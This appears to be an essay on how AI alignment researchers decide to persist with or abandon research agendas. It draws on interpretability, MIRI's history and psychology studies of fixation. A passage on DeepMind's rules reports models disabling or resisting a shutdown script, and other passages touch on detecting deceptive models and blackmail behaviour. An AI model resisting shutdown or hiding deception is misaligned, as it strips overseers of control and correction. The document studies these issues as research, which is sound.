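The author compared full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run step by step. Without one, a programmer has to make the program print messages and guess from them what went wrong, and may hold a false assumption for a long time without noticing. Similarly, researchers who see only a model's behaviour may be unable to tell whether it is plotting against them or merely confused. Knowing why a safety method works should also help people predict when it will stop working, which matters if future AI systems differ greatly from today's.

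The author also pointed to measurable progress. A circuit is the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out another large part of the network. By 2025 the OpenAI team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test such a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average values and check that the model still behaves the same way.

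The author acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair. The 2022 team explained an existing model, while the OpenAI team trained new models designed to be easier to understand. The author guessed that the technique would extend to existing models. That guess matters to the case for staying, because a company will not replace its best model with a much weaker one just because it is easier to understand.

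Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. The author took this as good news, because the field can measure progress for a long time before it runs out of harder tests. A sceptic could reasonably see it as a sign that the field is far from its goal. Both would agree that progress on easier tests is useful only if it leads to progress on the strict ones.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which proxy task to trust. The OpenAI author judges an explanation by how completely it accounts for a behaviour. The DeepMind team wants to judge reverse-engineering, like everything else, by whether it helps with practical tasks. Each agenda does better by its own measure. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, people who pursue full understanding expect it to be useful in ways that nobody can fully specify in advance. If they are right, a practical test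 chosen today could miss the benefit. But someone could make the same argument for almost any agenda, so people who pursue full understanding should still be able to say what they expect to achieve in the meantime.

One critic of the OpenAI author's post argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. To be certain of any answer about the system, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it could make the answer wrong. The critic had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but had become less optimistic because networks can compensate when researchers switch off a part. The critic still wanted others to pursue most of the ambitious agendas, because they might produce new tools and apply to very different AI systems.

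A supporter replied that a deeper understanding of models might remain useful for longer. If developers use a sign of deception to correct their models, they may teach the models to hide the sign, whereas a deeper understanding might let them find and fix the cause. The supporter thought people should call an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. By that standard, a method that works only on small models today may deserve support. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within three years could accept this argument and still leave the agenda, because the results might come too late.

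Work on ambitious interpretability was still being published in 2026, including a retrospective on a workshop about statistical physics and a set of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The agenda had survived, but that doesn't show that its supporters were right to stay. As a better test, the OpenAI author proposed building a version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, that people can interpret. If researchers built one and it helped them interpret GPT-2, the case for staying would be much stronger. It would be weaker if their methods kept working only on small models designed for the purpose. The test for the pragmatists is whether their simple techniques keep working as models get better at hiding what they are doing.

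### MIRI's attempt to find new foundations

Since 2014, MIRI's researchers had worked mainly on the mathematics of how an AI system could reason about itself and a world larger than itself. In early 2017 they privately began another line of research, which *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes in general terms. They were looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-adjustment method that produces nearly all modern AI. They hoped that systems built on these foundations would be easier to understand and align.

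Soares called this "blue sky" research and said it would not soon be used for practical tasks such as sorting pictures of cats. Progress meant becoming less confused about what alignment and intelligence are, and for the moment MIRI had to judge that mostly by abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. Nobody there expected the research "to die soon", and some hoped it might eventually lead to solutions for the whole list of basic alignment problems.

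The people who started MIRI's new work were senior in the report's sense, so long commitment did not stop them from making a radical bet. But the bet stayed close to their existing view of the problem, and changing that view would have been a much larger change than trying a new approach. Soares described the work as a new approach to the same sort of problem, and told readers who were not excited by MIRI's earlier theories that they probably wouldn't like the new work either.

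By December 2019, MIRI's researchers felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed by how few concrete results they had. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

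Soares's main argument for stopping was that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so if a project was going slowly enough, it was better to give up and try something else. In the earlier calculation of when to switch, a short deadline usually favoured staying, because retraining used up too much of the remaining time. Soares reached the opposite conclusion because he thought the old project had little chance of finishing at all, which made even a slow change better than staying.

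MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the organisation would scale back the research and look for "new angles of attack". Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the old research. Soares still had some hope for the theory, but recognised that a rescue would take time away from finding a better plan. Someone protecting a sunk investment would probably have put the rescue first.

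MIRI had enough money to admit the failure and still pay its staff, which some founders do not. It had already received about $6.4 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and other donors, and it decided not to run its usual winter fundraiser until it had a clearer plan. Nothing in its account suggests that it would have hidden the failure if money had been short.

MIRI's secrecy made its failure less useful to others. In Zollman's model, a stubborn researcher helps her colleagues because they can see her results. MIRI kept most of the technical details private, so an outsider who wanted to try something similar in 2021 would have known that capable people had been disappointed, but not where the approach had failed.

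### How far did MIRI change its view?

After losing confidence in its own project, MIRI did not become more confident in other people's. In the same update, its leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most other alignment proposals and expected that whatever they tried next would not resemble the popular approaches. One failed attempt at a hard problem is no reason to expect a different attempt to succeed, and it may be a sign that the problem is harder than people thought. The leaders' pessimism may therefore have been reasonable, though a critic might call it entrenchment.

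The critic would have a stronger point about the assumption behind MIRI's pessimism. In 2018 MIRI's leaders wanted new foundations because they believed that AI systems built on principles like those of current ones would be too opaque to align in practice. The failure of their own project did not test this belief, so they could give up the project and remain just as sure of it. Testing it requires attempts to align ordinary neural networks, and MIRI could regard successes on current models as too easy to count.

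In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for more promising plans and supported its older research on a smaller scale, according to a later update from the organisation. It made a larger change in January 2024, when it turned its attention to policy and public communication. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

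This was partly a change in MIRI's view of the problem. In 2018 Soares had thought it "very possible" that research would clear up enough of the confusion in time, but by 2024 MIRI no longer expected any technical group to manage that. It had changed its method and its agenda, then given up hope of a technical solution and looked to governments instead. It still held the belief behind all of these efforts, that very capable AI would probably be catastrophic and that current methods could not make it safe.

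MIRI's leaders may have seen the danger correctly from the start and changed their plans sensibly as time ran out, or they may have kept interpreting each new development through a schema formed before modern language models existed. Both would look the same from outside, so the persistence of their belief in the danger is not enough to show that they were entrenched.

### Theorists who continued

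MIRI's 2020 update also praised the work of Vanessa Kosoy, then one of its research associates. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that researchers could use to prove that an AI system is safe. Ordinary theories of learning often assume that the true description of the world is among the learner's hypotheses. This cannot hold for an AI system smaller than the world it is trying to understand. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to model how an agent could reason well without that assumption.

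MIRI found the theory interesting because it seemed to apply to many separate problems, from decision theory to how an agent should reason about itself. This is a good reason to persist, since an idea that solves several problems it wasn't designed for is more likely to reflect something real. Theorems also give Kosoy feedback that the lie-detection researcher lacks, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author hopes. But a theorem can be true of an idealised agent and still be of little use for understanding a real neural network, and proving more theorems will not show whether the theory has this problem.

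In a postmortem of the field, John Wentworth accused other researchers of avoiding the hard problems. His own agenda is based on natural abstractions. He hypothesises that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will come to describe the world with similar high-level concepts because those concepts summarise the information that matters at a distance. A tree, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the road needs to know only a few facts about it. If he is right, researchers could look inside an unfamiliar AI system for concepts that people already use and perhaps point it towards goals they care about.

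Changes in the technology should do less damage to such an agenda than to one built around a particular kind of model. A claim about minds in general would still apply if today's language models were replaced, but a detector might stop working. So a theorist like Wentworth may sensibly ignore a year of news that would make an experimental researcher change course.

DeepMind's results are weak evidence against his natural abstractions hypothesis. Smith and colleagues concluded that current autoencoders were far from finding a set of true concepts inside a model, and that it was unclear whether such concepts exist. The results don't justify abandoning the hypothesis, because the concepts might exist in a form that autoencoders are badly suited to finding. That explanation would be much less convincing if several quite different techniques also failed to find them.

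### Ngo on money, power and belonging

In *What just happened?*, an essay about alignment research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, Ngo (2026) argues that many researchers justified work that made AI more capable by saying that it would also make AI safer. He writes that the future could go so many ways that people can usually find one in which the work they want to do is helpful. He also argues that a wish to stay in "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security" often limits openness to alternatives.

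One of Ngo's examples is an agenda that changed without anybody announcing it. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They justified training models on human feedback as a first step towards those methods. Ngo writes that the next step, "to a first approximation", never came, and that the first step helped companies build popular chatbots. Christiano has defended his work and denies that this kind of training was very important to ChatGPT's success, but Ngo finds his arguments unconvincing.

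If Ngo is right about this history, a list of announced pivots misses an important way agendas end. A researcher can keep the name of her agenda and her reasons for it while her daily work becomes something else. She never has to decide to stop, so she never has to admit a failure or defend a new plan. Her colleagues may not notice that nobody is working on the original agenda anymore.

Ngo's best evidence is about himself. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted a post criticising the alignment community's silence about AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he is now horrified by how deferential he was. He has no obvious reason to invent these admissions. He infers other people's motives, sometimes from meetings he attended and sometimes from published papers. He also thinks alignment researchers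 consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size.

The social ties he describes differ from both entrenchment and sunk investment. A researcher could recognize a better idea and feel no regret about her past work, yet stay because her friends and income depend on the agenda. New arguments would not change her decision, but a job offer from people who thought differently might. Junior researchers can have these ties too. A recruit who has just moved across the world to join a laboratory may depend on it more than its founder does.

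Neither of the two announced changes tests Ngo's charge well, because Nanda's team kept its employer and MIRI's leaders kept their organisation and allies, although some staff left. One could suggest that DeepMind's new approach suits a company better than pure science does, but Ngo does not accuse Nanda's team of this, and the team denies it. His essay also praises Anthropic's early interpretability work as real science. A better test would be to follow people who came to think their organisation was doing harm and record how long they took to say so or leave.

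### How much a few public cases can show

These cases cannot show how often senior researchers change course. People who drift away from an agenda seldom publish an account of it, and those who privately lose faith but stay leave no public record. In the survey of scientists mentioned earlier, fewer than a fifth of the losses of confidence had become public. If alignment researchers behave similarly, the announced changes are a small share of the total and come from unusually candid people.

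The reasons in the table come from the people who made the decisions, who usually gave them afterward. Nanda's team had a new approach to promote, and a tidy story about learning from mistakes helps to promote it. MIRI had no replacement ready in 2020 and left open why it had failed, so a new plan is less likely to have shaped its account. Nobody can rerun either case with a less invested founder, and nobody yet knows whether the abandoned approaches would have worked.

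| Case | Original bet | Adverse evidence | Change and its level | Stated reasons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: autoencoders | Break a model's activity into readable concepts | Linear probes did better (early 2025) | Lower priority, early 2025 (method) | Few clear wins over simple methods | Comparing models; studying deceptive and reasoning models |
| DeepMind: reverse-engineering | Understand networks almost completely | Slow progress (2024–25) | Main goal dropped, announced December 2025 (agenda) | Disappointing progress; newer models offer more to study | Safety problems with proxy tasks |
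| Kantamneni and Engels | Autoencoders help when data are poor | Gains vanished against strong rivals (by February 2025) | More negative view, 2025 (method) | No consistent advantage | Call for stronger comparisons |
| MIRI: new foundations | Build AI that is easier to align without gradient descent | Few concrete results (2019–20) | Scaled back, December 2020 (agenda) | Too slow for the deadline | Search for new plans |
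| MIRI: technical research | Clear up enough confusion in time | Slow progress across the field (by 2024) | New strategy, announced January 2024 (view of the problem, in part) | Field very unlikely to be fast enough | Policy and communication |
| OpenAI author: ambitious interpretability | Understand networks fully | Every technique scores zero on the strictest tests (2025) | None | Simpler circuits; very large payoff | More work on small, readable models |

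## Which practices make it easier to change course?

If a simple practice could remove most of an old agenda's influence, seniority would be a poor reason to pass over a researcher for a radical project, even if entrenchment increases with seniority. Seeing which practices work can also help identify why a researcher hasn't changed course. A warning should help someone who has failed to notice an alternative, while a change of manager should help where someone is defending an old decision.

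### Warnings and breaks

Luchins tried the simplest remedy, a warning, by telling some of the groups working on his water-jar puzzles "don't be blind". This cut the Einstellung effect by about 55 per cent, according to Neroni and Crilly's *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (2020). In one of Luchins's studies, college freshmen used the long recipe in 77 per cent of their solutions to the first two puzzles that had a shortcut, according to Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951). A 55 per cent cut from that level would leave the long recipe in about 35 per cent of solutions.

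Later warnings have a mixed record. Neroni and Crilly describe an experiment in which telling people to avoid the bad features of some example solutions eliminated the examples' influence. But in 1993 Smith, Ward and Schumacher told participants that such examples had restricted other people's creativity, and the participants still copied them as much as people who got no warning. Luchins and Luchins had also become less hopeful by 1950. In the opening of a paper from that year, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, they call most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect "quite ineffective".

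Warnings may fail because people accept that the bias exists but assume it affects others. Neroni and Crilly tested this online with university students. One group solved five jar puzzles with the long recipe, tried a sixth that had a shortcut, and were then told whether they had missed it. A second group read a lecture about the same effect and had to pass a quiz on it. A control group did arithmetic with the recipe and was told nothing about fixation. Everyone then looked for the shortest path of words through grids of letters. Only a ten-letter path solved the first six grids, but the seventh also had a six-letter path.

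On the seventh grid, 33 of the 35 people who had read the lecture took the long path, as did 35 of the 38 controls. Among those who had seen their own performance on the jar puzzles, 26 of 36 took it. The lecture made no detectable difference, and the demonstration helped only a minority. Even that result is fairly shaky, because Neroni and Crilly excluded 59 of their 168 recruits for not completing the tasks properly, and the demonstration group had just practised a very similar kind of puzzle. On a final grid that only the short path could solve, most people in every group failed.

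Reading about Einstellung probably helps a senior researcher as little as the lecture helped the students. Reviewing her own record might help more. If the researcher who builds lie detectors had written down what she expected from each new version, she could count how often she had blamed the training data and how often better data had fixed the problem.

Breaks have better support. Silveira tested them with a puzzle in which people must join four short chains into a necklace on a small budget. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its links to join the other three, but the obvious plan is to link the chains end to end, which costs too much. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes how Silveira interrupted people 13 minutes after they got stuck and gave some of them four hours off before they tried again. It reports that breaks raise the solution rate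 on this puzzle. Across 117 studies of many kinds of problem, a break improved performance by 0.32 standard deviations on average, and by 0.65 on tasks that call for many different ideas.

A break may work because people forget what misled them. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people tried to solve word problems with misleading cues. They were more likely to succeed after a break if they could no longer recall the cues, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. But a two-week break won't make a researcher forget an assumption she has used every day for eight years, so breaks should help most with habits from the past month. For older assumptions, a year working in another field seems more promising, since Dane expected attention outside the domain to limit entrenchment.

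Changing the materials can also weaken a habit, though not reliably. *Einstellung defused* reports two experiments in which people who worked with real jars at a sink persisted with the long recipe less than people who worked on paper. Luchins and Luchins had little success with real jars and liquid in 1950.

Temporarily banning a favourite method may work better than the common advice to look for a second solution before accepting the first. The chess players who missed the shorter mate were already looking for a second solution, and they found the shorter mate only once the familiar one was impossible. The lie-detection team could spend a month trying to catch deceptive models without reading their internal activity.

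Pressure seems to make fixation worse. Shulman describes experiments from around 1950 in which people stuck to the old method more when they had less time to reflect. Threats to people's self-esteem also made them slower to abandon a method that had stopped working. A laboratory that responds to a bad result with a tight deadline and a hostile review may therefore make its researchers more likely to stick with the old method.

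### Who decides when to stop

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that a project was failing. The three that worked best were making bad outcomes less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and judging people by how they made their decisions instead of by the results. When people's reputations depend on the result, they have a reason to keep funding a failing project. Judging them by how carefully they weighed the evidence lets them stop and still look competent.

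The last remedy failed in the only replication listed in *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues closely followed the original materials and procedure and found no effect of judging either the process or the outcome. They again found no effect in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger version of the treatment. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that people who must justify their process search for information more fairly, but that this takes time to affect their decisions. If so, the remedy might work better over a three-year grant than in an hour at a laboratory, but the failed replication leaves little reason to rely on it.

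Minimum targets were not part of that replication, but later research tested a similar practice with managers launching a new product. The managers distorted incoming information to make the launch look more successful than it was. Committing in advance to their own stopping rule did little to prevent this, perhaps because they found it hard to choose a good rule for such a complicated decision. An informed rule from an outside source reduced both the distortion and the commitment to the losing product. So a founder who sets her own threshold for stopping probably gains little protection, and would do better to let a well-informed colleague with no stake in the agenda choose it.

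An organisation can also hand the whole decision to someone else, as the banks discussed earlier did when they changed the person in charge of a loan. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. He found no support for another common prescription, reducing the risk of project failure. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt returned to Staw's task in 2022 to test whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, with mixed results.

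Most of these experiments use a failing project, so any remedy that made everyone quit sooner would look like an improvement. But in research, abandoning a good idea may do as much harm as persisting with a bad one. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester studied the two errors separately in experiments with innovation managers, and found that having persisted with a failing project affected the managers' later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one. A laboratory that changes who makes its stopping decisions should therefore also track what happens to the ideas it drops.

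### DeepMind's time limits and proxy tasks

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering, it also published rules for deciding when to drop a project. The rules apply mainly to exploratory work, in which a researcher follows her curiosity. She sets a time limit before she starts. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if there is no sign of progress. At least every few days, she asks what the main idea is and whether she has been sidetracked. When the time is up, she looks for a proxy task and ideally talks to someone outside the project. If she has no proxy task but wants to continue, she may have one extension, also with a fixed limit.

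The team considers a proxy task good if success would make the researcher more confident of progress towards the final goal. The task can be as simple as predicting how a particular change to a model will alter its behaviour. The prediction should not depend on the method's own vocabulary. For example, a researcher might be studying whether a model can tell that it is being tested. She could take a pattern of internal activity from prompts about testing and add it to the model's activity. Showing that this makes the model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that one feature in an autoencoder seems to represent awareness of tests.

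The team warns that researchers can fool themselves with proxy tasks too. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a test made of such admissions but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically. A test based on the lies planted in the lie-detection researcher's small models could have the same fault. She would need to ask regularly how a detector could pass her test and still miss real deception.

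Another of the team's rules is to try the simplest methods first, including methods outside a researcher's speciality. The team had investigated why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The investigators specialised in the internals of models, but they began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. Researchers at another organisation, Palisade, later found that some coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. The rule probably reduces fixation more than a deadline does, because it makes specialists try methods they would not have chosen first.

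DeepMind's team supports its rules with examples from its own projects, and has not compared teams that follow the rules with teams that don't. The research on managers gives a reason to doubt the rule that researchers set their own time limits, because it lets them choose their own stopping rule. Talking to an outsider helps, but the outsider only advises. The experiments on time pressure also suggest that people with two weeks to show something may fall back on what they already know how to do.

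### Would such rules end slow bets too early?

Critics worry that short time limits favour quick wins over breakthroughs, and DeepMind's team concedes they might be right. Its example is a project supervised by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They then arrived at testable questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had tried to find proxy tasks at the start. It thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser rules because the group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

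The team replies that researchers must make a decision when the time limit is up, but they can decide to carry on if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they do so deliberately. They can also try a different approach to the same problem every two weeks. The limit should be longer in areas where results take longer, such as designing new kinds of network. The team thinks many researchers persist too long rather than stop too soon.

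This reply is less strict than the rule of one extension, and a committed researcher nearly always has another idea. One commenter proposed a stricter exception, under which a researcher could continue without a proxy task if she could explain both why one is hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. Someone replied that this was reasonable but "a high bar". Written milestones are one way for a theorist to meet that bar.

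### A three-year agenda with written milestones

Suppose a theorist wants three years to develop a mathematical theory of how AI systems form goals. She and a colleague give it a 30 per cent chance of being sound, meaning its assumptions fit real AI systems well enough to be useful. Before she starts, they write down a milestone for each year and estimate how likely she is to reach it, both if the theory is sound and if it is not. Each row of the table assumes she reached the earlier milestones, and the numbers are illustrative.

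| Milestone | Chance of reaching it if sound | Chance of reaching it if unsound | Chance the theory is sound if she reaches it | Chance it is sound if she misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: prove the main theorem for a very simple agent | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Year 2: extend it to an agent that learns | 70% | 20% | 71% | 20% |
| Year 3: predict something about a real network that existing methods cannot | 60% | 5% | 97% | 50% |

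The last two columns follow from the rule for updating odds. She starts with odds of 3 to 7. A miss in the first year has a 20 per cent chance if the theory is sound and a 50 per cent chance if it is not, so

odds after the miss = 3/7 × 0.20/0.50 = 1.2/7,

which is about 15 per cent.

Suppose they also agree that another full year is worth funding only if the theory has at least a 25 per cent chance of being sound. A miss in either of the first two years would then end the agenda, but a miss in the third would not. By then the theory would have passed two tests that an unsound theory usually fails, so even after the miss it would be more likely to be sound than when she began. If she and her colleague had agreed only to "stop after a miss", they would have ended the agenda in the third year despite that evidence.

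The critics' objection is partly valid here. A sound theory has a 20 per cent chance of missing the first milestone and a 24 per cent chance of reaching it but missing the second. The rule would therefore end 44 per cent of sound agendas within two years, though it would also end 90 per cent of unsound ones.

Allowing one short extension after each missed milestone would change these figures considerably. Suppose a sound theory reaches the milestone during the extension half the time and an unsound one a fifth of the time. The rule would then end only 24 per cent of sound agendas, but the share of unsound ones that survive into the third year would rise from 10 to 22 per cent. Out of 100 such agendas, the extensions would save about six sound ones and allow about eight more unsound ones to continue. The extensions are worthwhile if a sound theory is worth far more than a year of one person's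 salary.

A committed researcher is most likely to go wrong in the column for an unsound theory, where she estimates her chance of reaching each milestone if her theory is wrong. If her first milestone were to publish two papers, she might reach it 95 per cent of the time whether or not the theory was sound, so she would learn nothing about the theory from reaching or missing it. She may not notice this because she finds it hard to imagine in detail how her theory could be wrong. A colleague from a rival agenda would find that easier and should fill in the column.

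### Do opponents change each other's minds?

The theorist and her rival may not agree about those numbers, however long they talk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents look together for the evidence that would settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies methods of prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group were experts in the field, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters with excellent records in prediction tournaments, put it at 0.12 per cent.

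Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. They expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30 per cent and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent.

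This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to change a founder's mind through a good debate. It is also evidence against blaming seniority, because most of the superforecasters had no alignment agenda to protect, yet they changed their views no more than the experts did. However, the participants were debating the risk from AI as a whole, which is a view of the problem. Opponents might make more progress on a narrower question that an experiment could answer within months, such as whether a detector trained on small models will work on a large one.

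### Would AI agents make it cheaper to try something else?

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks such as writing and running experiments, could make it easier to explore a rival approach. DeepMind's team says one of the field's successes is that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to do. The lie-detection researcher could have agents build a basic version of a system in which weaker models monitor stronger ones, and she could compare it with her detector before moving any staff.

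In the earlier break-even calculation, she needed 3.5 years left to justify a year of retraining. If agents cut the retraining to three months, she would need only about 0.9. But agents would probably help with her present work too. If they doubled her yearly chance of success on both agendas and the retraining still took a year, the break-even point would stay at 3.5 years. It would also be 3.5 years if they cut the retraining to three months but raised her present rate from 1.0 point a year to 1.3, with the alternative still at 1.4.

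Agents are most likely to encourage a change of course when they help more with the new work than with the old. Experimental work is easier to check than conceptual work, so agents may draw theorists towards experiments more than they draw experimenters towards theory. That would make it easier for theorists to abandon a slow, uncertain project, but fewer people might be willing to start one.

A low-effort trial can also mislead the researcher who orders it. If agents build a poor version of the rival system and it fails, she may conclude that the idea itself is bad. Someone who believes in the rival idea should choose the test and check the agents' work. The researcher should write down beforehand what result would persuade her to spend three months on the idea herself.
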